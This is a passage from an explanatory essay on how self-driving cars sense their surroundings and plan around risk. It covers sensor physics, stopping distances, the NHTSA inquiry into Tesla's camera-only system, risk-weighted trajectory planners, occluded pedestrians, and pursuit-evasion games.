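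Some of the cues take time to develop. In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns installed an automated driving system in two Mercedes sedans. The system judged distance by how objects shifted or grew between video frames. Miller explains that this worked when the Mercedes was slowly overtaking another car, but was dangerous when a car cut in sharply, because the system needed several frames to locate it. Networks today are far better at estimating distance, but they still need a usable image. Low sun can wash out a camera's image, fog and dust hide what is behind them, and at night a person in dark clothes reflects little of the headlights' beam.

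Lidar supplies its own light and times the echo:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time the pulse takes to go out and come back. The echo from an object 100 metres away returns in about 0.67 millionths of a second. A timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres at any range. Darkness makes no difference, but fog, snow, spray and dust scatter the pulses, and very dark surfaces reflect little of their light. Bright road signs reflect too much, which distorts the picture around them, and Waymo (2026) changed its latest lidar partly to prevent this. Lidar also can't tell a red light from a green one.

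Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much more easily than light. It gets distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the change in the echo's frequency, so a single measurement can show that the vehicle ahead is braking. But conventional radar gives little detail. If it can't separate objects less than one degree apart, at 100 metres it may merge things 1.7 metres apart, such as a stopped car and a metal sign beside it. Waymo's newer "imaging" radar gives a denser picture and also estimates the size of objects.

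Adding radar doesn't help if the software discounts its readings. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white tractor-trailers crossing highways in Florida. Tesla's cars had forward radar as well as cameras in those years, and the company began to drop the radar only in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Miller treats the crashes as failures of vision, since the camera systems did not pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. But engineers of driver-assistance systems also commonly filtered out radar echoes from things that were not moving along the road, because bridges and signs would otherwise make the car brake for no reason.

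### How far a car must see to stop

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / 2a + g

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and g the gap it should leave. At 70 mph, the British motorway limit, v is 31.3 metres per second. Take the same assumptions as in the bus example: half a second to react, braking at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, and a one-metre gap. The car travels 15.6 metres before it brakes and another 61.2 metres while braking, so it has to detect a stopped lorry at least 78 metres ahead.

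Suppose the tyres can manage only half that deceleration on a wet road. The braking distance doubles to 122.4 metres, and the car has to detect the lorry 139 metres ahead. If it detects the lorry at 78 metres, which would be soon enough on a dry road, the car will hit it at about 49 mph.

These are minimum distances, because they assume that the software recognizes the lorry at once and that the car brakes as hard as the road allows. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, gives more cautious figures of 96 metres at 70 mph on a dry road and at least double that, or 192 metres, in the wet. Gentler braking, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 180 metres even on a dry road. A sensible target for sensor range on motorways is therefore about 200 metres, with enough detail at that distance to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a shadow.

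A car that can't see that far can still be safe if it slows down. In fog on a wet road, with 50 metres of clear view, the same formula allows about 40 mph. This works only if the software can detect that its view has shrunk to 50 metres. That may be difficult, because images of fog and of an empty road can both contain no detectable vehicles.

### Combining sensors with different weaknesses

The American military's research agency, DARPA, ran a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, and none finished. The best entrant, Sandstorm, had cameras, lidar, radar and GPS, but got stuck on a rock after 7.4 miles. A year later Stanford University's Stanley completed a 132-mile course. Miller credits the car's ability to merge its sensor readings into one consistent model of its surroundings. When dust blocked the cameras and lidar, radar could still pick up metal obstacles.

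A calculation with invented numbers shows the benefit of combining sensors that have different weaknesses. Suppose that 1% of a car's driving is in dense fog, and that its camera misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 in clear air and one in 5 in fog. Overall, the camera misses about one vehicle in 330. Suppose the car also has a second sensor, and that the two fail independently in any given weather. If the second sensor has the same weaknesses as the camera, both miss about one vehicle in 2,500, nearly always in fog. If it is instead a radar that misses one vehicle in 100 in any weather, both miss only about one in 33,000, even though the radar alone misses about three times as many vehicles as the camera.

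Extra sensors also bring extra false alarms. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, it will sometimes brake on a clear road, and the driver behind may not stop in time. If it brakes only when all the sensors detect one, it loses most of the benefit of the extra sensors in fog. Musk's objection therefore raises a real engineering problem. But the software can adjust for the conditions, for example by relying less on the camera in fog, and removing the radar also removes its correct readings.

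### Where Waymo and Tesla stand

Waymo has kept all three kinds of sensor while cutting their number and cost. The system it described in February 2026 has fewer than half as many cameras as its previous cars. The cameras are 17-megapixel and have built-in cleaning for rain, grime and ice. Short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can accurately measure the distance to objects in the image, such as an opening car door. Microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle is visible. Waymo says lidar has become much cheaper over five years, which weakens Tesla's 2019 cost argument, though cameras are still cheaper.

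In August 2026 Waymo said that cameras "aren't enough" for driverless operation at scale, and cited its 200 million driverless miles. Those miles are good evidence that combining sensors works, but weaker evidence that cameras alone would fail, because Waymo did not drive them with cameras alone. Waymo tested the question more directly while training its models. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," he said. The article gives no figures for the difference, and better visibility doesn't translate directly into fewer crashes. Axios concluded that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but doesn't settle the debate.

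Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, made the same case in a talk at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Waymo's researchers have also tried driving without lidar or radar. Fortune (2025) reported that their experimental model, EMMA, helped with detecting objects and mapping roads, but that the company listed three obstacles to using it as a driver on its own: it lacked lidar and radar, it was expensive, and it could handle only a small number of image frames.

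Tesla has not changed course. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so its passengers can't take over if the cameras fail. In November Tesla began giving some owners a new version of Full Self-Driving, which the company claims has led to a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla doesn't say what it is comparing the new version with.

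### The inquiry into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024, after Teslas using Full Self-Driving crashed four times in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of those crashes killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the case covered an estimated 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

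The alleged defect is in software that Tesla added when it dropped radar, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

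Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the glare problem. Working from the camera's raw light measurements could plausibly recover detail around a low sun. It would help less with dust or fog, which scatter the light from an object before it reaches the lens.

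In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considered the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances, anyone could repeat the stopping calculation for a Tesla in each condition.

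Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answer about detection distances was still due in August. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the inquiry.

The inquiry is about whether the car warned its human supervisor in time, not whether cameras alone are adequate for driving. It's hard to tell from nine crashes how common the problem is, especially since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency also hasn't compared these cars with similar ones that have radar. But a robotaxi has no supervisor to warn, and its software won't slow the car in response to poor camera visibility that it fails to detect.

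### Predator eyes and prey eyes

People who compare sensors to animals are usually thinking of eye placement. A cat's eyes face forwards, and their overlapping views help it judge the distance to its prey. A sheep's eyes are on the sides of its head, so it can watch for threats almost all round, but their views overlap less and so help it less in judging distance.

In *Why Do Animal Eyes Have Pupils of Different Shapes?* (2015), Martin Banks, William Sprague, Jürgen Schmoll and colleagues found that pupils fit the same pattern. They compared 214 land species and worked out the optics of each pupil shape. Species with vertical slits were very likely to be ambush predators active by day and night, while those with horizontal pupils were very likely to be prey with eyes on the sides of their heads.

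A vertical slit pupil is narrow from side to side, which keeps vertical edges sharp over a wide range of distances, so the animal can judge distance by comparing the positions of those edges in its two eyes. The slit is also tall, so horizontal edges blur quickly when they are nearer or farther than the point of focus, and the amount of blur also helps the animal judge distance. Blur is most useful in this way to animals close to the ground. Of the 65 ambush predators with forward-facing eyes, 44 had vertical slits, and 36 of those were less than 42 centimetres tall at the shoulder. Tigers and lions, which are much taller, have round pupils.

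A horizontal pupil lets in more light from in front, behind and the sides, and less from the sun overhead. It also keeps the image of the ground sharp, which helps an animal running over rough terrain. When a sheep lowers its head to graze, its eyes rotate so that the pupils stay level.

The comparison illustrates that detail in one direction and coverage in every direction are different needs, but it fails for cars in several ways. An animal with two eyes has to trade overlap for coverage, while a car can have as many sensors as its makers will pay for. Even Tesla's arrangement, which is said to resemble human vision, has eight cameras around the car. Lidar and radar measure distance without any overlap between two views. And a car needs good distance measurement ahead to avoid danger, as a prey animal does, because it is travelling at 31 metres per second towards whatever is in front of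 it.

### A lidar that picks its targets

AEye, an American lidar company, makes a sensor that singles out targets. Its founder, Luis Dussan, had worked on military targeting systems before cars. The company also cites human vision as a model. In *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles*, James Doty, a neurosurgeon who advised AEye, and Blair LaCorte, who was its chief executive, explain that people constantly scan a scene, fix on the objects that matter and respond to them. They say AEye's lidar can likewise "search, acquire, and act". Their account comes from the company selling the sensor.

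AEye's lidar can vary where it sends its pulses, while a conventional lidar repeats the same scan pattern whatever is in front of it. In the simplest version, engineers fix one pattern in advance. A second version switches between stored patterns according to the map, the car's speed or the weather. A more advanced version changes the pattern during scanning. If the camera or radar detects a child near the kerb, for example, the lidar sends more pulses there. The most advanced version also predicts where objects will move next.

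Aiming a lidar's pulses can greatly increase the detail it captures. Suppose a lidar fires 100,000 pulses per scan over a view 120 degrees wide and 25 degrees high. If it spreads them evenly, about five hit a person standing 139 metres away, the stopping distance on a wet motorway. Five points may show that something is there, but they reveal little about what it is. If the lidar puts half of its pulses into the 2% of the view around that person, about 120 hit the person, enough to show a human outline and perhaps a moving leg.

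The company also claims that its lidar scans more than 200 times a second, compared with about 10 for current vehicle sensors, and detects objects up to one kilometre away. At 70 mph, a car covers 3.1 metres between scans at the lower rate and 16 centimetres at the higher one. Faster scanning can therefore cut about three metres from the wet stopping distance of 139 metres. It may help more by showing sooner whether the child is walking towards the road. One kilometre is about seven times the wet stopping distance, but Doty and LaCorte don't say what kind of object their lidar detects at that range. A large reflective sign is much easier to detect than a pedestrian in a dark coat.

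To send more pulses to one area, the lidar has to send fewer everywhere else. In the example above, a second person elsewhere in the view now gets two or three pulses instead of five. If the lidar puts 90% of its pulses into the chosen area, the second person gets a pulse only about every other scan. The software may never notice the second person without extra pulses, but the lidar sends those to things the software has already noticed. Human attention fails in a similar way when a driver watches for a gap between cars and pulls out in front of a motorcycle.

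Doty and LaCorte say that the sensor keeps scanning its surroundings while it focuses on the most important objects. For a defensive car, this must be a firm requirement. Designers can set a minimum pulse density for the whole view and let the lidar redirect only the remaining pulses. They can also let the cameras and radar trigger a closer scan of places the lidar has neglected, which works best if the cameras and radar cover the full view themselves. With these measures, a sensor that locks on to a pedestrian serves the same purpose as the sheep's wide view, because the planner uses the extra detail to keep the car away from the person.

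## Calculating risk and choosing the manoeuvre that lowers it

Once the sensors and software have listed the nearby objects, the planner chooses a path and a speed. If it is built to reduce risk, it estimates how likely each person is to get hurt on each path the car could take, and how badly. It then weighs that harm against the path's delay and discomfort.

### From candidate paths to a choice

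*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source planner that makes each of these estimates explicitly. When a car using it catches up with a cyclist, the planner first generates candidate paths by combining different positions in the road with different speeds. For example, seven positions and nine speeds give 63 paths, some of which pass the cyclist while others stay behind.

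A neural network then predicts the cyclist's most likely path over the next few seconds, with a bell-shaped spread of probabilities around the predicted position at each moment.

From this, the planner computes the chance that the car and the cyclist will collide. Say the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres when the car draws level. If the car leaves a gap of 90 centimetres, the cyclist has to stray three standard deviations to touch it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 740. Widening the gap to 1.2 metres cuts the chance to about 1 in 32,000.

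The next step is to estimate the injury if they do collide. Geisslinger and colleagues use a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1, based on the chance of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. The main input is how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 95% of the car's speed, and the car's by only 5%. Curves fitted to American crash records convert the change into harm, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers deliberately left out age and sex, so the planner can't favour one pedestrian over another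 on those grounds.

The expected harm of path *a* is then

H(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ × pⱼ(a) × hⱼ(a)

Here pⱼ(a) is the chance that person *j* is in a collision if the car takes path *a*, hⱼ(a) is the expected injury to that person in the collision, and wⱼ is the weight designers give to that person's safety. If all the weights are 1, this is the earlier formula for risk, organized by person.

A single collision can look possible at many successive moments along a path, so adding up the risk at every moment would count it several times. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues instead uses the highest risk at any one moment. This avoids double counting, but it understates the risk of a path on which the car has two separate chances of hitting the same person.

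Finally, the planner adds the other costs and picks the path with the lowest total:

J(a) = H(a) + c₁ × delay + c₂ × discomfort

The constants c₁ and c₂ convert delay and discomfort into units of harm. Before comparing the paths, the planner checks each one against a maximum acceptable risk. If passing the cyclist exceeds the maximum and staying behind does not, the car stays behind, however much time passing would save. If no path is acceptable, the planner compares them by risk alone.

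### A child behind a parked van

Speed affects both the chance of a collision and the injury it causes. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at speed v and takes t seconds to react, its speed u when it reaches the child is given by

u² = v² − 2 × 7 × (15 − v × t)

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time. At 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), a car with a one-second reaction time has 1.6 metres left to brake and hits the child at 12.5 metres per second.

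Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, provide a way to turn these speeds into injuries. The two IIHS researchers analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian. Their data contained too many severe crashes, so they reweighted the cases to match national figures. For a pedestrian and vehicle with the sample's average characteristics, the chance of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of u kilometres per hour is

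p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (u − 42.79)))

The table applies this curve, and the matching curves for moderate and fatal injuries, to the child behind the van.

| Approach speed | Reaction time | Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 1.0 s | 12.5 m/s (28 mph) | 71% | 44% | 5% |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 0.3 s | 5.1 m/s (11 mph) | 21% | 6% | 0.2% |
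| 9 m/s (20 mph) | 1.0 s | Stops in time | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The quicker reaction prevents most of the harm, but slowing down prevents all of it, even with the slower reaction. At 13.4 metres per second, the car would have to react within 0.16 seconds to stop in time. With a faster reaction, however, the car needs to slow down much less. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds, it can stop in time when it approaches at 12.5 metres per second, only about 2 mph slower.

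These injury figures are only a proxy for a child's risk, because Monfort and Mueller left out pedestrians under 16. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues found in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians* that children in German crashes were at higher risk of injury than young adults. Risk also depends on the vehicle's height. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, the 44% chance of serious injury becomes about a third for a car of median height and more than two-thirds for a pickup. Height makes little difference at low speeds. At 15 mph, the risk is 9% for the car and 11% for the pickup, according to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024).

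The planner also has to weight the harm by the chance that a child is there. Say a child steps out at this distance on one pass in 100,000. Over a million passes at 13.4 metres per second, the slower-reacting car would seriously injure 4.4 children and the faster-reacting one 0.6. Outside a school at drop-off time, the chance might be one in 1,000, and both injury counts would be a hundred times higher.

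A real crash in January 2026 resembled this example. According to the US accident investigation board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), a driverless Waymo car was passing a queue of stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph. A nine-year-old got out of one of the stopped vehicles, crossed quickly in front of it and ran into the Waymo's path. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The child reported minor injuries.

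Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver in its model would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The same figures suggest that a slightly lower approach speed would have prevented the collision. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, a reduction of at least 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a car braking equally hard from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the child. This assumes steady braking, and the child would also have moved slightly by the time a slower car arrived.

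Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. All of these would be good reasons for a planner to estimate a higher chance that a child is about to step out.

### Planning around blocked views

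A planner can slow for the child only if it accounts for people the car's sensors can't detect. The usual method is to add "phantoms", imaginary road users placed in the hidden parts of the scene, and plan as though they might emerge.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that estimates where hidden vehicles might be and assigns more risk to larger hidden areas. It converts that risk into a range of safe speeds, then prepares one path that continues forward for a better view and a fallback path in case something appears. The planner mainly adjusts speed because, according to the paper, expert human drivers usually respond to blocked views by slowing down rather than changing their path.

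The simplest version of this method can make a car drive more slowly than necessary, because it assumes the car will never see into a hidden area. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* also accounts for what the car will be able to see later. It tracks everywhere a hidden road user could have reached, and rules out places once the car sees they are empty. It then builds a tree of plans, with separate branches for seeing someone and for seeing nobody.

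Suppose the car can see into the gap in front of the van from 20 metres away. At 13.4 metres per second, with a 0.3-second reaction time, it needs 16.8 metres to stop. It can therefore keep its speed until it sees into the gap, then brake if someone is there or carry on if the gap is empty and nobody could reach it in time. The planner is designed to guarantee that the car avoids hidden road users, however unlikely they are to be there, but any such guarantee depends on assumptions about how fast they can move.

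Moving sideways, away from the van, can also help. By similar triangles, doubling the sideways distance between the car's sensor and the van doubles the distance from which the sensor can see a given spot just beyond the van. The extra sideways distance also means a child has further to run before reaching the car's path. A planner that only sets a speed limit for the original path misses this option.

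*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) offers a way to include the risk from hidden vehicles in planning. The researchers added invented hidden vehicles to recordings of real traffic and used this data to train a system that maps risk around the car. The planner uses the map to compare paths. One planner they compared it with turns the risk from hidden areas into a speed limit. A learned map could in principle distinguish a van outside a school from a van on an empty industrial road. But the map's probabilities are only as realistic as the method for inventing hidden vehicles, which determines how often they appear in the training data.

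### Limiting the worst outcomes

Many recent planners consider more than average harm. For example, a planner might compare two paths across 100 predicted futures. The first path is harmless in 99 of them and causes 40 units of harm in the other. The second causes half a unit in every future, perhaps because the car brakes firmly with someone close behind. The first has the lower average, 0.4 against 0.5, but its worst outcome is 80 times as bad.

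A planner could set a limit on harm and require the car to stay within it in at least 95 futures out of 100. The lowest limit that a path can meet is its "value at risk". The first path is harmless in more than 95 futures, so its value at risk is zero, and the measure leaves out the one bad future. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) rejects value at risk because it doesn't account for how severe the worst outcomes are.

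The alternative is conditional value at risk, the average harm in the worst few per cent of futures. With M futures sorted from most to least harmful, and α the share that counts as the worst,

CVaR_α(a) = (1/k) × (harm₁ + harm₂ + … + harm_k), where k = αM, rounded up

With α at 5%, the planner averages the five worst futures. The first path now scores 8 and the second 0.5, so the planner would choose the second.

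*RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, uses conditional value at risk as a compromise between planning for the average future and planning for the single worst one. The robot maximizes its average progress minus a penalty for conditional value at risk. The penalty is meant to stop the robot from committing to a gap that is usually wide enough but sometimes closes. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies the same measure to how far a car falls short of a safe distance from others, which discourages both frequent and large shortfalls.

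*RiSE-Drive* (2026), a system published in November, adds it to a planner that learns to drive from camera images. The system generates several candidate paths and several ways the traffic could develop, and scores each path in each of them. A path's final score is

J = μ − λ₁ × (μ − CVaR) − λ₂ × σ

where μ is its average score, CVaR is the average of its lowest scores and σ measures how much its scores vary. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how cautious the system is. A path that scores well only if the traffic does what the system expects can therefore lose to a slightly worse path that holds up in all the futures.

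A better reason to penalize the worst outcomes is that the planner's probabilities are often wrong, particularly for rare and severe outcomes. If its probabilities and harm scores were exactly right, the penalty would make the roads slightly more dangerous, because a fleet makes the same choice millions of times and the number of people it injures depends on the average harm. In the example above, choosing the second path a million times causes 500,000 units of harm, compared with 400,000 for the first.

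Conditional value at risk only partly solves that problem. If harm occurs in fewer than 5% of futures, the average over the worst 5% is 20 times the overall average. The measure therefore gives the child behind the van up to 20 times as much weight, which won't be enough if the planner has underestimated the chance a thousandfold. And if the planner samples only 100 futures, a one-in-100,000 event will almost never be among them, and extra weight has no effect on a harm that wasn't sampled. As in simulator training, the designers have to add the child to the sampled futures deliberately and then correct the risk estimate for having done so.

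### How far to trust the probabilities

The bell-shaped curve in the cyclist example shows how wrong the estimates can be. If the car leaves a gap of 1.5 metres, or five standard deviations, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million that the cyclist will stray that far. Real cyclists surely hit potholes and fall off more often than that. The curve may describe ordinary wobbling well, but it contains almost no information about falls.

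More data improves estimates of rare events only slowly. If a fleet passes 100,000 parked vans and no child steps out, the true chance per pass could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the 95% confidence level. The fleet would also need separate estimates for school streets, market days and other conditions, each based on many passes.

Designers can correct a planner's common errors by comparing its predictions with what happened. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to correct the predicted clearance between the car and other road users. In a simple version, the designers check 1,000 past predictions and find, say, that the planner overestimated the clearance by more than 40 centimetres in only 50 of them. They then subtract 40 centimetres from every new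 prediction. In situations like those in the sample, the corrected figure should be too high only about 5% of the time. The correction may be too small in situations that are rare in the sample, such as a child running into the road.

*Watch out for the risky actors* (Jha, Miao and colleagues, 2021) defines risk as the share of the car's safe paths that other road users remove, rather than relying mainly on collision probabilities. If the car would have 40 safe paths on an empty road and traffic leaves it 10, the risk is 0.75. A car that keeps this number low still has safe paths to take when a prediction fails. In the paper's simulated test, one car changed lanes and later braked hard, and the prediction error jumped both times. Jha and colleagues note that such sudden moves are hard to predict with any model. But their measure doesn't account for severity, so losing a path to a traffic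 cone counts the same as losing it to a child.

The planner needs a precise probability only when the decision is close, and how close it is depends on how bad a delay would be.

### The price of a second

Slowing from 13.4 to 9 metres per second for the van delays the car by about 1.3 seconds, if it changes speed gently and covers 15 metres at the lower speed. Over a million passes, that adds up to about 350 hours. With the one-second reaction time, slowing down prevents 4.4 serious injuries over those passes, or one for every 80 hours of delay. Few people would think that too much. If five other cars are stuck behind, the total delay rises to 480 hours per injury prevented, which still seems well worth it.

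If the designers decide that preventing a serious injury is worth 8,000 hours of one car's time, the car should slow whenever the chance of a child stepping out is more than about one in ten million. An estimate of one in 100,000 could be 50 times too high and the car should still slow. Errors in the estimate matter much more when the chance is near the threshold, for instance on a road where pedestrians almost never appear.

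Geisslinger and colleagues note that speed limits already trade risk against travel time. They did not choose a trade-off or a maximum acceptable risk for general use, and argue that a social consensus among road users should set both. They also want to leave room for individual users to choose. That is harder to defend for the trade-off between risk and delay, because an impatient passenger would save time while the child would bear the risk. In Santa Monica, the Waymo had already dropped off its passenger, so slowing down would have delayed nobody on board.

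### Whose risk counts

The weights wⱼ in the formula for expected harm determine how the planner trades one person's safety against another's. Companies have a commercial reason to give passengers more weight, since people prefer to ride in cars that protect them. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the effect of this by running three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios. One minimized only the car's own risk, one ignored risk, and their "ethical" planner considered everyone's risk.

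The ethical planner's benefit appeared mainly in its own risk estimates. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, it put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. In the simulated crashes, harm to other road users was similar with both planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

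Their planner minimizes total harm but also penalizes unequal risks and the worst possible injury, whatever its probability. It gives less weight to people who create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from exploiting the car's caution. The researchers did not test this rule because the other road users in their simulations could not react to the car.

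The penalty for inequality can make the car choose a path that is worse for one person and no better for anyone else. Suppose one path exposes a passenger to 2 units of risk and a cyclist to 6, while another exposes both to 6. The first path has an average of 4 and a difference of 4, for a total of 8. The second has an average of 6 and no difference, for a total of 6. With the equal weights that the researchers used, and the same worst possible injury on both paths, the car would choose the second path because its total is lower. A designer who wants to protect the cyclist could instead give the cyclist's harm a greater weight.

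Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the earlier planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may predict both vehicles' paths exactly, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there and could easily move into its path. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain every other road user is about what the car will do.

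They tested it in 683 scenarios with three settings: minimizing the car's own risk, minimizing everyone else's, and minimizing the average of the two. Compared with minimizing only the car's own risk, minimizing the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered other road users' risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. It slowed the car very little. At T-junctions, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the car covered at most 1.2% less distance. Minimizing only other people's risk worked worst, since it put the car in much more danger without consistently making the others much safer.

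The average setting sometimes made the car more assertive. In one merging scene, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict it, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also never reacted to the car. The percentages are changes in calculated risk and don't show how many crashes the planner would prevent.

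### Cars that freeze

Every move in traffic carries some risk, so a planner that allows none will never find an acceptable path. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). The further ahead a robot predicts in a crowd, the wider the area each person might occupy. Eventually these areas cover every way forward, and the robot stops.

Raising the maximum acceptable risk gets the car moving, but it is easy to raise it too far. Even if the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury for each five-second plan, a car that was always at the limit would seriously injure somebody about every 1,400 hours, because there are 720 such periods in an hour. A limit per manoeuvre is safe only if the car stays far below it nearly all the time.

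*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* addresses deadlock by letting the car accept a little risk when it has no risk-free option. The planner penalises any risk it accepts and caps the amount at each step. The cap is based on a safety requirement that covers a longer series of steps. The validity levels used by Geisslinger and colleagues also prevent deadlock, because their planner always picks the best available path, even if none meets its usual standard.

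Making a planner too averse to risk can also break its calculation. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a cost function that grows exponentially as outcomes get worse. If risk aversion is set too high, the cost of every path heads towards infinity, a failure known as "neurotic breakdown", and the planner can't tell which path has the lowest cost.

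Stopping has its own risks, and a planner should calculate them as it does for any other path. A stationary car may get hit from behind, force cyclists into traffic or delay an ambulance. Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. A limit on risk may not have caused this, but a fleet of cars that stopped because of one would obstruct traffic in the same way.

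Trautman and Krause argued that a robot moving through a crowd has to predict how people will respond to its movements, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. Without this, better predictions of each individual would not solve the problem. A car that makes such predictions can edge into a merge when it predicts that the driver behind will slow down. But the more its planner relies on other people giving way, the closer the car comes to making progress by forcing them to.

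## Planning as if another road user were trying to hit the car

A planner can also assume the opposite, that other drivers won't give way and may even be trying to hit the car. Brad Templeton's *School of Fish Test* proposes a public demonstration in which robot cars of several makes circulate on a track while a sceptic in an ordinary car tries to hit them, and may swerve, brake suddenly or drive against the traffic. The robot cars pass if the sceptic can't hit any of them. In another version, a pedestrian walks into the traffic and tries to touch a car, like a diver trying to touch a fish in a school.

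Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, also sketched how they might avoid a road user who tries to hit them. Each car identifies everything around it and forecasts where each thing will probably go and where it could go. Other cars can't stop or turn instantly and people can only run so fast, so the area each could reach is limited. If that area overlaps the self-driving car's path, the car plans an escape route and keeps it clear. Templeton would measure a road's capacity by how many cars fit on it with those gaps left open.

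Unlike a risk calculation, this test doesn't discount the sceptic's worst move for being unlikely, even if no driver has ever made it in traffic, so the planner can't go wrong by underestimating the likelihood of a rare event. It can still face a situation with no escape. Templeton admitted that his method "breaks down a bit" in dense two-way traffic, where there may be no room to dodge an oncoming car. It might also be impossible to avoid a car right alongside that turns sharply.

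### The homicidal chauffeur

The mathematics behind this approach comes from pursuit-evasion games, in which one party tries to reach another, who tries to stay out of reach. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied these games in a 1951 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the best-known one, the "homicidal chauffeur" game, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless, empty car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly.

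Let R be the turning radius, γ the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and ℓ the distance at which the car hits the pedestrian. Isaacs showed that the chauffeur can always win if

ℓ > R × (√(1 − γ²) + γ arcsin γ − 1)

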